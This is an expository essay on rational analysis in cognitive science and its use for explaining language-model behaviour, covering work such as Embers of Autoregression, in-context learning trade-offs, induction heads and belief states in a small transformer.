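In an invented deck of 100 cards, ten have an A and twenty have a 2. If the rule holds, ten of the twenty cards with a 2 also have an A. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only two do. Finding an A behind the 2 therefore raises the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.83, and finding another letter lowers it to 0.36. The first outcome has a probability of 0.3 and leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty, and the second has a probability of 0.7 and leaves 0.94 bits. The average left over is about 0.85 bits, so the expected gain is 0.15 bits. Of the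 eighty cards without a 2, eight have an A if letters and numbers are unrelated, and none do if the rule holds. A participant who turns over the 7 will therefore find no A nineteen times out of twenty, and the probability of the rule will then rise from 0.5 to 0.53. The expected gain is only 0.05 bits.

| Card | Gain in bits if 10 cards in 100 have an A and 20 have a 2 | Gain in bits if 80 have an A and 90 have a 2 |
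|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.15 |

When A and 2 are rare, the best order in which to turn the cards is A, 2, 7, K. How many cards people turn depends on how much effort they are willing to spend. Those who turn one should pick A, those who turn two should pick A and 2, and those who turn three should pick A, 2 and 7. These three choices account for 86% of responses.

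When A and 2 are common, the order changes completely, so the prediction depends on the assumption that people treat the things a rule mentions as rare. Chater and Oaksford defend this as a sensible default, because most things are not falling or clanging at any given moment. But nobody measured how rare such things are, and Reijula points out in *How could a rational analysis model explain?* that the support comes from plausible general considerations, such as how finely words divide up the world. The model fits the experimental results very well if A has a probability of 0.22 and 2 has a probability of 0.27, but that doesn't show that people encounter them at those frequencies.

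The assumption makes the risky prediction that people should choose differently when the experimenter makes A and 2 common. Chater and Oaksford report that several experiments confirmed this. Reijula, looking at a larger literature some years later, calls the findings inconclusive. The goal is also a problem, because the calculation treats the four cards as a sample from a large deck. A participant could reasonably take the rule to be about only the four cards on the table, and then A and 7 is the right answer however rare A and 2 are.

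### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Some of these problems don't arise for language models, because the goal is known and samples of Internet text give a fair idea of the environment. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) adopted Anderson's scheme, treating the training task as the goal, the training data as the environment and the architecture as the source of limits. They compare this to predicting that birds which bury seeds will have good spatial memories. Clark's nutcrackers, which hide thousands of seeds a year, do better than scrub jays on memory tests.

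Their main prediction, that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, rests on Bayes' rule. The most probable output given an input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how common the output is overall. In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text. A system that represented the cipher perfectly would give every other message a first factor of zero, so the second factor would make no difference. A trained network's representation is seldom that accurate, so some wrong messages have a first factor above zero, and common messages have an advantage.

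For example, rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a network that decodes rot-13 imperfectly reads "bjy" and, from those letters alone, favours "owl" over "own" by 30 to 1, but the sentence so far is 1,000 times more likely to end in "own". Combining these odds gives about 33 to 1 for "own", which is wrong. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 does make this kind of mistake. McCoy and colleagues gave it a coded sentence about people building "a bridge of their owl", and it replied with "own". When they swapped one word of an ordinary sentence for a less plausible one, GPT-4 produced the more plausible word more often than the correct one.

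The results from 2023 fit the prediction well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. The gap between counting to 30 and counting to 29 comes from the same work. To check that large numbers weren't simply harder, the researchers compared common numbers with their rarer neighbours on both sides, and accuracy was still much higher for the common ones.

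They also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Complexity can't explain this pattern, but people often use a shift of one to introduce ciphers and Julius Caesar used a shift of three, while hardly anyone uses two. Sorting is a better test because the prediction is sometimes that there will be no difference. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on the first and 32% on the second. Ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%.

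One result fits less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched, yet GPT-4 was better at shifts of one and three. They suggest that its training data differed from their sample. OpenAI has not published the data, so they may be right, but step 6 makes this kind of adjustment rather easy.

McCoy and colleagues add that they don't claim GPT-4 computes either factor in the formula. It might produce the same behaviour in some other way.

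### What remains in newer models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early test of whether the effect would outlast a change in training, because it was trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that the preference for common tasks had mostly gone. It returned when they made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. It also appeared in the length of o1's reasoning, which was far greater for acronyms made from the second letters of words than for those made from the first, although o1 was almost perfect on both.

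The preference for common answers was more persistent. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues argue that we should expect both findings from a system trained first on next-word prediction and then for reasoning. That seems right in hindsight, but before the test they thought the new training might either remove the effect or leave it in place.

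Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, on ciphers made from English words and from nonsense words. With a shift of three, it decoded all of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense. They suspect that it had memorised how common words look in code, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When GPT-4o had to encode text, English words helped a great deal with a shift of three (64% against 4% for nonsense) and not at all with shifts of six or nine, as one would expect if it had memorised examples of the famous shift-of-three cipher. But when it had to decode, English helped at every shift, including nine (68% against 32%). A preference for likely answers explains this better than memorised examples do. With only 25 texts in each condition, the evidence is suggestive at best.

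The most extensive recent evidence comes from *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026), which asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols in longer and longer lists. Each model counted accurately up to its own limit, usually higher in newer models, and then failed suddenly. Past the limit, the answers were often far from the correct count and clustered on round numbers, most often 500. Letting a model reason at length used several times as much text but barely changed the limit.

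Dai and Fan attribute the collapse to a limited supply of internal states that act like fingers for counting on. McCoy's formula can also explain their results. While a model can track the count, only one answer is plausible, so how common the number is has no effect and a gap like the one between 29 and 30 disappears. When the model can no longer track the count, many answers are about equally plausible and it tends to give a common one. If so, the effect is now limited to cases where several answers are plausible, and those have become rarer as models have improved. A model that can run code may avoid the effect altogether by writing a counting program.

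### Whether the optimum explains anything by itself

All of these accounts predict behaviour without describing a mechanism, and Reijula asks what they could explain. Reijula adopts the view that explaining why something is one way and not another means identifying what it depends on, so that one can tell what would have happened if things had been different. Rational analysis doesn't identify how behaviour depends on the parts of the mind, since it deliberately leaves them out. It might still identify how people's behaviour depends on their environment. Or it might only identify how the *best* behaviour depends on the environment, a relationship that would hold even if nobody behaved that way.

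Reijula thinks that most rational analyses achieve only the last of these. They describe the opportunities that an environment offers, which is useful for designing artificial systems and for noticing when people fall short. To explain what people actually do, researchers would need evidence that behaviour stays close to optimal across a range of environments, which they have seldom collected. They would also need to establish the goal. Chater and Oaksford interpret people's card choices as efficient information gathering, but a strict falsificationist would consider the same choices a well-known error, and the choices alone can't settle who is right. Critics have used this difficulty to argue more broadly that rational analyses are unfalsifiable.

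By this standard the memory analysis does fairly well, because R. B. Anderson's group changed how often people needed an item after each delay, and the forgetting curves changed accordingly. McCoy's account falls in between. It implies that if "29" had been as common as "30" in the training text, GPT-4 would have counted to both about equally well. Comparisons across dozens of numbers and tasks support this, but McCoy and colleagues did not test it by retraining GPT-4 on altered text.

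Biologists have used optimality explanations for decades, and a standard case shows how much they can account for without a mechanism. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, describes Geoffrey Parker's study of dung flies, which copulate for 36 minutes on average. A male that stays longer fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and takes time away from finding other females. Parker measured how fertilisation rises with time and found that searching and guarding take another 156 minutes per mating. To fertilise the most eggs per hour, a male should leave when one more minute would add fewer eggs than his average minute over the whole cycle, which happens at 41 minutes. The calculation also shows that the best time would be longer if females were harder to find.

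Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation this is. Elliott Sober, Steven Orzack and Angela Potochnik treat it as a causal explanation that describes natural selection but leaves out the causal roles of genetics and chance. Rice replies that the model doesn't describe selection either, since it leaves out which flies lived when and how the average moved towards 36 minutes. It represents a trade-off and the point where the population should settle, whatever route it took. Rice adds that a trade-off isn't an event and so can't be a cause, although the outcome depends on it.

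Rice is surely right that the model does not trace any steps, but the explanation may still depend on causes. It works only if something pushes the population towards the best available time and holds it there, and Parker assumes that selection does this. If dung flies had arrived at 36 minutes by accident, the calculation would still be correct but would explain nothing about them. Rice partly concedes this when he argues that accurate predictions are not enough, and that biologists need separate reasons to believe that the trade-offs in a model were at work in the real population. Parker had such reasons, because he measured the costs and benefits before calculating the best time.

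Training pushes a network towards the best solution, and anyone with the code can watch this happen. But it doesn't guarantee that the network will reach that solution, or even one that resembles it. Chater and Oaksford give the example of a salesman who wants the shortest route through a set of cities. There are usually many routes almost as short as the best one, and some of them visit the cities in a completely different order. Someone who calculated the best route would predict the length of the salesman's journey very well but might get nearly every turn wrong.

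Dai and Fan found that Gemma 3, a model whose weights Google has published, counted correctly up to 26 symbols, failed at 27, and then kept giving answers such as 60 and 100. Its training on human text explains well why the wrong answers were round numbers, but not why the errors started at 27.

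## How environmental and internal limits point toward a mechanism

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found artificial intelligence, compared human behaviour to the cut of a pair of scissors. One blade is the task environment and the other is the person's computational capacity, and studying only one blade won't explain how scissors cut. Explaining Gemma 3's counting errors also seems to require looking at both environment and capacity, since its training text accounts only for the round numbers and some limit inside the network presumably accounts for the rest.

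The environment rules out mechanisms that would fail at the task. If a network reliably gives the exact product of two long numbers, it can't be estimating from their first digits. Internal limits rule out mechanisms the system couldn't run. Someone who can keep only a handful of digits in mind isn't using the school method to multiply ten-digit numbers without paper, even though that method would give the right answer.

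Perfect performance is rather poor evidence about a mechanism, because many mechanisms would produce it. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) illustrates this with chess endgames, following an argument that Simon and Allen Newell made in 1972. If a position has one winning move, a grandmaster and a computer will both play it, and the rules of chess and the wish to win are enough to explain why. A losing move needs another explanation, and so does a habit of preferring one of two equally good moves. A researcher can learn something about the player's memory and way of searching from such errors and preferences.

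### Departures from the ideal as clues

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, compares this kind of reasoning to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers used Newton's law of gravity to calculate how Uranus should move, given the Sun and the known planets. Uranus strayed from the calculated path, but the errors became clear only after astronomers allowed for a subtle interaction between Jupiter and Saturn. Under Newton's law, the cause had to be something with mass, and the pattern of errors indicated where it was. Astronomers looked there in 1846 and found Neptune.

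The psychological version assumes that people do as well as they can with the resources they have. Researchers calculate the ideal behaviour, find that people depart from it in some regular way, and look for a limit that would produce the departure. They add this limit to the model, calculate the best behaviour again, and look for smaller departures that the first one had hidden. They therefore have a reason to calculate the ideal even when they know nobody achieves it.

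But a departure may also mean that the theory is wrong. Astronomers reasoned about Mercury in the same way and predicted a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury strays from its calculated path because Newton's law is slightly inaccurate. Psychologists would find such a mistake harder to notice, since they can't look for a memory limit directly, as astronomers can look for a planet. As a safeguard, Fleig-Goldstein requires that a limit introduced to explain one departure also improve predictions about other behaviour.

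### The best program that a machine can run

Anderson kept assumptions about processing limits to a minimum, for fear that analysts would invent whatever limits they needed. Lewis and colleagues make the limits part of the problem. They describe a machine *M*, which may be slow, noisy or forgetful, and consider every program that could run on it. They then predict that the system will behave as if it runs the program with the highest expected utility:

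*P*\* = arg max E[*U*(*h*)], over all programs *P* that *M* can run.

Here *h* is the history of everything the machine observes and does while running *P*, and *U* measures how good that history is. E averages *U* over the histories that could occur in an environment, and over the environments to which the system has adapted. "Arg max" picks the program with the highest average. Without the restriction to programs that *M* can run, the formula gives the best behaviour for a machine with no limits.

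The psychologist works out which program is best. People need not have done this calculation themselves, as long as they ended up with that program somehow. The psychologist chooses the program without using the behaviour to be explained, because otherwise a good match between the program's predictions and that behaviour would prove little.

In one experiment that Lewis and colleagues analyse, people answer a tone with a spoken response and a visual pattern with a button press. They earn money for speed but lose some if the button press comes first. Response times vary, so someone who aims for a very short gap between the two responses will sometimes give them in the wrong order. To see how the best gap depends on this variability, suppose that a trial in the right order earns 100 points, minus one for every 5 milliseconds between the responses, and that a trial in the wrong order loses 100.

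| Planned gap | Reversals, steady machine | Average points | Reversals, noisy machine | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 30% | 33 | 40% | 14 |
| 100 ms | 10% | 62 | 25% | 35 |
| 200 ms | 1% | 58 | 5% | 52 |

Of these gaps, 100 ms is best for the steady machine and 200 ms for the noisy one. If someone who cares about the points settles on 200 ms, a psychologist can infer that their response times are probably noisy.

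The analysis compared two theories of what the mind can do at once. In one, a bottleneck forces the mind to select responses one at a time, while in the other it can select two together. In experiments that require two responses, people are slow to give the second. The best programs under both theories also delay the second response, so the delay alone doesn't reveal a bottleneck, although many psychologists had thought it did. The exact response times were more informative, because the one-at-a-time theory predicted them better.

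Another of their studies tested whether the limits were necessary. Participants looked along a row of six four-letter strings and judged whether all of them were English words. When the payoff favoured accuracy, people looked at each string for longer, as the model predicted. The researchers then removed the delays in the eye-movement system from the model and worked out the best program again. The predictions became worse, even when the researchers chose the level of visual noise that suited each version best. This is some evidence that the delays shape people's strategy.

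Simon wrote in 1955 that an organism's environment "may lie, in part, within the skin", and Lewis and colleagues see this as close to their own view. Fleig-Goldstein reads Simon as less optimistic, holding that people reason well until they run out of time or memory but don't necessarily use either in the best way. The arg max formula needs the stronger assumption that they do, so a person who uses a poor strategy within real limits will mislead an analyst who assumes that the strategy is the best available.

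Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop, makes the same strong assumption. It usually defines the best strategy as the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the time and effort its computation takes. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues used this to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. If each adjustment away from the starting number takes time, it makes sense to stop before the bias is gone.

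### From an ideal observer to an algorithm

The formula is most useful to someone who already has a machine in mind. Many researchers start with only a calculation of the ideal response. *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2016) describes how they get from that calculation to an algorithm. The calculation is usually Bayesian, which means it combines a prior (how probable each possibility was beforehand) with new evidence to give a posterior (the updated probability).

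In their example experiment, people see white bars and judge whether each belongs to category A or category B. The two categories are equally common. Bar lengths average 10 cm in A and 12 cm in B, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each. By Bayes' rule, an 11.5 cm bar has a 73% chance of belonging to B. An observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should answer B for every bar longer than 11 cm.

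Real people's answers change gradually around 11 cm, and some people favour one category. Zednik and Jäkel list four ways in which researchers adjust the ideal to fit:

- They can add a limit, such as noise in how people perceive length.
- They can suppose that people have adapted to a different environment, perhaps one where short things are more common.
- They can give people mistaken beliefs or private costs, for instance because the button for A is easier to reach.
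- They can accept that people are not optimal.

Several of these adjustments may fit the same answers but suggest different things about the mind. If perception is noisy, people should also struggle to tell an 11.0 cm bar from an 11.1 cm bar when categories don't matter. If the bias comes from an awkward button, it should reverse when the experimenter swaps the buttons.

Researchers next propose an algorithm, often the one they used to calculate the ideal. Zednik and Jäkel call this the push-down heuristic. A researcher who calculated the ideal with Bayes' rule will hypothesize that the brain represents probabilities and combines them by the same rule. But the same answers follow from the much simpler rule "say B if the bar is longer than 11 cm". A researcher who had expressed the ideal that way would have proposed that people compare lengths with a fixed cut-off. So we can't conclude from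 people's almost optimal responses that their neurons compute with probabilities, although some neuroscientists have done so.

Changing the conditions can help distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the experimenter announces that A is now four times as common as B. By Bayes' rule, the best cut-off becomes about 11.7 cm, so people who combine probabilities should immediately start calling the 11.5 cm bar an A. People with a learned cut-off might need many trials of feedback before they shift it. An immediate change would be better evidence for combining probabilities than the original match, but it would not be conclusive, because someone with a learned cut-off could work out a new one from the announcement.

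Researchers can also borrow algorithms from machine learning and statistics, or favour an algorithm that would work for many tasks. Zednik and Jäkel regard these heuristics, like the push-down heuristic, as pragmatic. They suggest hypotheses worth testing, but which ones depends heavily on the tools a researcher happens to know. Two other heuristics rest on evidence, one favouring algorithms that fit what psychologists know about memory and attention, and the other favouring algorithms that known kinds of neural activity could carry out. These two seem much better guides to the truth because they take account of the system's internal limits, the second blade of Simon's scissors.

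Research on how people learn categories illustrates several of these heuristics. Suppose someone wants to use insects' appearance to predict which ones sting. Anderson's ideal learner considers every way of sorting the insects seen so far into groups, and updates the probability of each with every new insect. Ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion, so no brain could do this. Anderson suggested that people commit to the most probable grouping after each insect and consider only how to extend it to the next one.

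Adam Sanborn and colleagues thought this shortcut arbitrary and borrowed several alternatives from machine learning. The best match to people was a particle filter, which keeps a small sample of groupings, picked at random in proportion to their probability, and discards the rest. With 100 groupings, it comes close to the ideal. With only one, it reproduces two ways people depart from the ideal. The order of the examples affects what people learn, presumably because they can't return to a grouping they have dropped. And if the ideal learner gives a grouping a 10% chance of being right, about 10% of people choose it, whereas ideal learners would all choose the most probable one.

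Fleig-Goldstein considers this a good example of departures leading to a mechanism, and reports simulations by Thomas Icard that take it further. In these, keeping ten groupings worked slightly better than keeping one. If people make the best use of their brains, the burden of keeping a second grouping must outweigh about 1% or 2% of the value of a correct prediction. Icard inferred this burden by assuming that people are optimal, and nobody measured it, so it can't yet count as evidence for that assumption. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that researchers still have to show that burdens of this kind predict anything else.

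### When an experiment is too simple

A task as simple as sorting bars leaves many algorithms possible. Carvalho and Lampinen argue that psychologists could rule out more of them with richer tasks (*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, 2025). One example comes from Anne Collins's research on how people learn which response earns a reward. With two or three pictures to learn about, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm behaves much like a combination of working memory and simple association. Adding a few more pictures overloads working memory, and the two accounts then predict different behaviour.

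Simple experiments can also make a good mechanism look bad. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 2009 that researchers should ask how evolution shapes the mechanisms behind behaviour, instead of assuming that it perfects each behaviour separately. Because selection can't prepare an animal for every situation, it is more likely to favour fairly simple rules that do well on average in a complex world, but may work badly in a simple experiment.

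Suppose a bird follows the rule of taking whatever offers the most food per second of waiting, and an experiment lets it choose between two pellets after 2 seconds and four pellets after 6 seconds. After either choice, it has to wait another 30 seconds before choosing again. The rule favours the two pellets, which provide 1 pellet per second of waiting rather than 0.67, but the four pellets provide nearly twice as much food per minute once the 30-second pause is counted. In the wild, a bird can start looking for its next meal as soon as it finishes eating, so the rule works well. The bird's mistake in the experiment therefore makes more sense as a clue to its rule than as the impatience someone would infer from the experiment alone, and its usual environment explains why it would have such a rule.

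### Memorising and generalising in a trained network

With neural networks, researchers can choose the environment and repeat the process of adaptation as often as they like. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to study in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input to do a task without any change to its weights. They trained small transformers on three kinds of problem and tried to predict the results from the training data and two general limits of neural networks.

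In the simplest problem, the network receives a sequence of balls drawn from a single urn and predicts the next ball. The urns differ in their mix of colours. Each training run used a fixed collection of between 4 and 4,096 urns. The number of urns, or of tasks in general, is called the task diversity.

There are two sensible ways to make the prediction, both Bayesian but with different priors. A memorising predictor considers only the training urns. It calculates the probability that the balls came from each one, then averages the urns' colour proportions, weighted by those probabilities. A generalising predictor allows for any possible urn. It counts the balls seen so far, adds one imaginary ball of each colour, and uses the resulting proportions.

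In an invented example, one training urn has 80% red balls, another has 20%, and the rest of the balls in each are blue. The network has seen six red balls and four blue. This result is 16 times as probable from the mostly red urn, so the memorising predictor assigns that urn a 94% probability and gives the next ball a 76% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it a chance of (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%. The memorising predictor's estimate is better if the balls came from a training urn, but the generalising predictor's is better if they came from a new urn with 60% red balls.

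The other two problems also allow both approaches. In linear regression, the network receives pairs of inputs and outputs, related by hidden coefficients plus noise, and predicts the output for a new input. In classification, it receives labeled items and then has to label a noisy copy of one of them.

| Problem | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor | Match between the researchers' formula and the networks |
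|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Identifies the likely training urns | Counts the balls in the sequence | Rank correlation of 0.97 |
| Linear regression | Identifies the likely sets of training coefficients | Estimates new coefficients from the examples (ridge regression) | R² of 0.97 |
| Classification | Recalls the labels of similar training items and ignores the context | Copies the labels of similar items in the context | Agreement of 0.92 |

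Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close each network's outputs were to those of the two predictors during training. Networks trained on few tasks soon behaved like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one throughout ordinary training. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised first and memorised later, a pattern researchers call transient generalisation.

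Judged by the training objective alone, this is strange. The memorising predictor almost always has the lower loss on the training tasks, so an ideal learner would always memorise. The networks depart from this ideal, and Wurgaft and colleagues explain the departure by two limits. One is that networks learn less and less from each further step of training. Their loss tends to follow a power law,

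*L*(*N*) ≈ *L*(∞) + *A*/*N*^α,

where *N* is the number of training steps, *L*(∞) is the loss that the network approaches in the long run, and *A* and α are constants. The other limit is a bias towards simple solutions. Other researchers had found both in many networks, so Wurgaft and colleagues did not invent them for the occasion.

### The log-odds equation

The researchers treat training as if it were weighing up the two predictors. By Bayes' rule, the log of a predictor's posterior probability is the log of its prior plus the log of the probability it gives to the data, up to a constant that is the same for both. Simplicity goes into the prior, which is proportional to 2^(−*K*^β), where *K* is the complexity of the predictor and β sets how heavily complexity counts. The data contribute minus the predictor's average loss, multiplied by the number of training steps that count as evidence.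 Subtracting the result for the generalising predictor from the result for the memorising one gives the log-odds:

η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − Δ*K*^β.

Δ*L* is the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorising predictor, so it is positive when memorising fits the data better. The *N*^(1−α) comes from the power law, because gains that shrink as 1/*N*^α add up to a total that grows more slowly than *N*. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. The constant γ sets the scale.

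Δ*K*^β measures how much more complex the memorising predictor is. It is the difference between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power β, multiplied by the natural log of 2. In theory, *K* is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. Nobody can compute that in general, so the researchers wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code together with any data it needs, and measured the file size. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its file grows with task diversity.

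The memorising predictor then gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)), the generalising predictor gets the remaining weight, and the formula's prediction is the weighted average of their outputs. With a weight of 0.7 on memorising, the example with six red balls and four blue would give a 71% chance of red.

As another example with invented numbers, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, Δ*L* = 0.05 and Δ*K*^β = 10. After 10,000 steps, the evidence term is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so η is −5 and memorising has a weight below 1%. After 40,000 steps, the evidence term equals the complexity penalty and the weight is 50%. After 90,000 steps, η is 5 and the weight is over 99%. Simplicity matters more than fit early on, but the evidence term keeps growing while the complexity penalty stays at 10.

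The switch comes when η is zero, which happens at

*N*\* = (Δ*K*^β / γΔ*L*)^(1/(1−α)).

Higher task diversity makes the memorising predictor more complex. It also reduces that predictor's advantage, because with enough training urns the two predictors give similar answers. If the complexity term doubled to 20 and Δ*L* halved to 0.025, the switch would move from 40,000 steps to 640,000. The formula therefore predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than task diversity, and without limit as Δ*L* approaches zero.

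### How well the formula does

Only α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' outputs. The researchers fitted them separately for each network design and version of a problem, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and testing on the rest. There were 72 versions with 11 training runs each. An earlier method fitted a separate weight to every combination, which would often have required more than 900 numbers instead of three. The formula's weights also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the networks were to each predictor, although the researchers had not fitted them to those distances.

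Wurgaft and colleagues tested the prediction about the switch by training networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million, far longer than the 100,000 steps of most runs. The networks did switch, and the time they took grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted. But in these two runs they moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted. Earlier work by Allan Raventós and colleagues had suggested that beyond a certain diversity a network only gets closer to the generalising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks were also getting closer to the memorising solution, and faster than to the generalising one.

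The three constants seem to describe something real about the networks. Without α, the formula predicts that memorising takes over much too quickly, and without β, it penalises complexity too heavily. Networks with wider layers had a lower β and memorised more, which makes sense if complex solutions are easier for larger networks. But the researchers estimated these constants from the same kind of behaviour they wanted to predict, rather than measuring a network's bias towards simplicity separately and then calculating when the network would switch.

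The derivation is also less rigorous than the equation suggests. γ is defined in terms of a predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with task diversity, yet the equation treats γ as a constant. The formula doesn't apply at the start of training, when a network behaves like neither predictor. The researchers tested its detailed predictions only on tasks from the training set. Networks trained at a constant learning rate, which keeps the size of weight adjustments the same, often stopped short of full memorisation. Gradually lowering the rate only sometimes fixed this.

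The formula failed in three versions of the classification problem. Networks with few items to learn memorised them, although the compressed code for the two predictors was about the same size and memorising had little advantage in loss. The predictions became good again when the researchers manually multiplied the size of the generalising code by five. By Fleig-Goldstein's standard, this correction is ad hoc until it also works elsewhere. But it is also the kind of clue Fleig-Goldstein has in mind, because it suggests that copying a label from the context, which takes very little Python, is much harder for a transformer.

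The formula predicts a network's outputs without access to its weights, and it doesn't show what any part of the network does. "Prior" and "posterior" are the analyst's terms. A half-trained network might contain both predictors and a mechanism that mixes their answers, or it might perform a single computation whose outputs happen to fall between the two. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of how training makes the trade-off or how a network weights different solutions.

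### Induction heads and competing strategies

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, traced much of in-context learning to pairs of attention heads. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later contains "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has marked the vector at "Okafor" as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the marked position and makes "Okafor" more probable as the next token. The same arrangement can copy labels by matching the current item to an earlier one and retrieving the label that followed.

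Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as models suddenly become better at using their context. When they removed these heads from small models, in-context learning got worse. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found that a different type of head, which represents the task that the examples demonstrate, matters more for learning from examples, especially in larger models. Many heads of this second type had started out as induction heads.

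The need for two heads in different layers may explain why the hand correction worked. The first head is of little use for copying until the second exists, and the second can't find anything without the first. Python code doesn't have this dependency, so its compressed size would understate how hard copying is for a transformer. This would independently justify the correction, but only if the classification networks were shown to copy in this way.

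But induction heads can't be the whole explanation of transient generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues used single-layer transformers for the urn problem, and these still generalised first and memorised later, although they never developed induction heads. The trade-off between loss and complexity covers both the urn networks and the classification networks, whereas an account that relies on induction heads would miss what they have in common.

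In 2025, Aaditya Singh and colleagues studied the switch itself in small transformers that learned to label items. Early in training the networks copied labels from the context, and later they relied on what they had stored in their weights, which agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues. But the later strategy was a hybrid, because the networks stored each item's label in their weights and still depended on that label appearing in the context. The memorising predictor for classification ignores the context completely, so it doesn't describe this strategy.

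Singh and colleagues also found that the two strategies shared some of their parts. In their set-up, copying could not emerge quickly on its own. It developed only because the slower strategy was building parts that both could use. They called this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Wurgaft's equation includes only competition, since a higher weight for one predictor always means a lower weight for the other. It also measures each predictor's complexity separately, but if the two share parts, a network that has half-built one has already built some of the other.

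The functional and mechanistic accounts therefore agree on the order of events but disagree about what the network ends up with and how it gets there. Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. To compare the accounts, researchers could add the hybrid strategy to the formula as a third predictor, or look for shared parts in Wurgaft's classification networks. They could also use a measure of complexity that depends on the network's architecture rather than on Python code. Liam Carroll and colleagues use such a measure for in-context regression and arrive at a similar trade-off, though they can't yet calculate the complexity of each predictor directly.

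The urn networks would allow an even more direct test, because the two predictors give different probabilities. In the invented example, a network halfway through the switch has seen six red balls and four blue, and gives red a probability of 67%. If the network contains both predictors and a part that sets their weights, then intervening on that part should move the probability anywhere between 58% and 76%, and should have the matching effect on other sequences. If nobody could find such a part, the formula would still predict the networks' outputs, but its weights would not correspond to anything inside them. In an even simpler setting, researchers have derived a transformer's attention weights from the ideal way to update beliefs and the constraints of its architecture.

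## From optimal prediction to attention weights in a small transformer

The simpler setting is an artificial source of text that uses only three letters. Because researchers define the source, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would believe after any string. They can then train a transformer on the strings and look for those beliefs inside it.

### A source with hidden states

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states that can't be observed and emits a visible symbol at each step. The chance of each move depends only on the current state. For example, someone in a windowless office might guess the weather from whether colleagues carry umbrellas. The weather tends to persist from one day to the next, and the umbrellas are an imperfect sign of it.

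The Mess3 process has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three letters with the same names. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2*x*. It then emits the letter matching its current state with probability α and each of the other letters with probability (1 − α)/2. If *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the matching letter 60% of the time. The string AACA then suggests state A, but the C could mean that the process left A and came back, or that it stayed in A and emitted a non-matching letter.

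A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the letters so far. To update it, an ideal observer first allows for a possible move. If state A had probability *p*, it now has probability 0.7*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*). The observer then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that this state would emit the letter that appeared, and divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1. In general,

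η′ = η*T*^(*z*) / (η*T*^(*z*)**1**).

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and *T*^(*z*) is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and emitting the letter *z*. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of seeing *z*.

At the start, each state has probability 1/3. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 0.6 for state A and 0.2 for each of the others. Allowing for a possible change of state before the next letter gives 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the second letter is also A, the products are 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.288 for state A and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for each of the others. The three products add up to 0.392, so the probability of state A becomes 0.288/0.392, or about 0.735.

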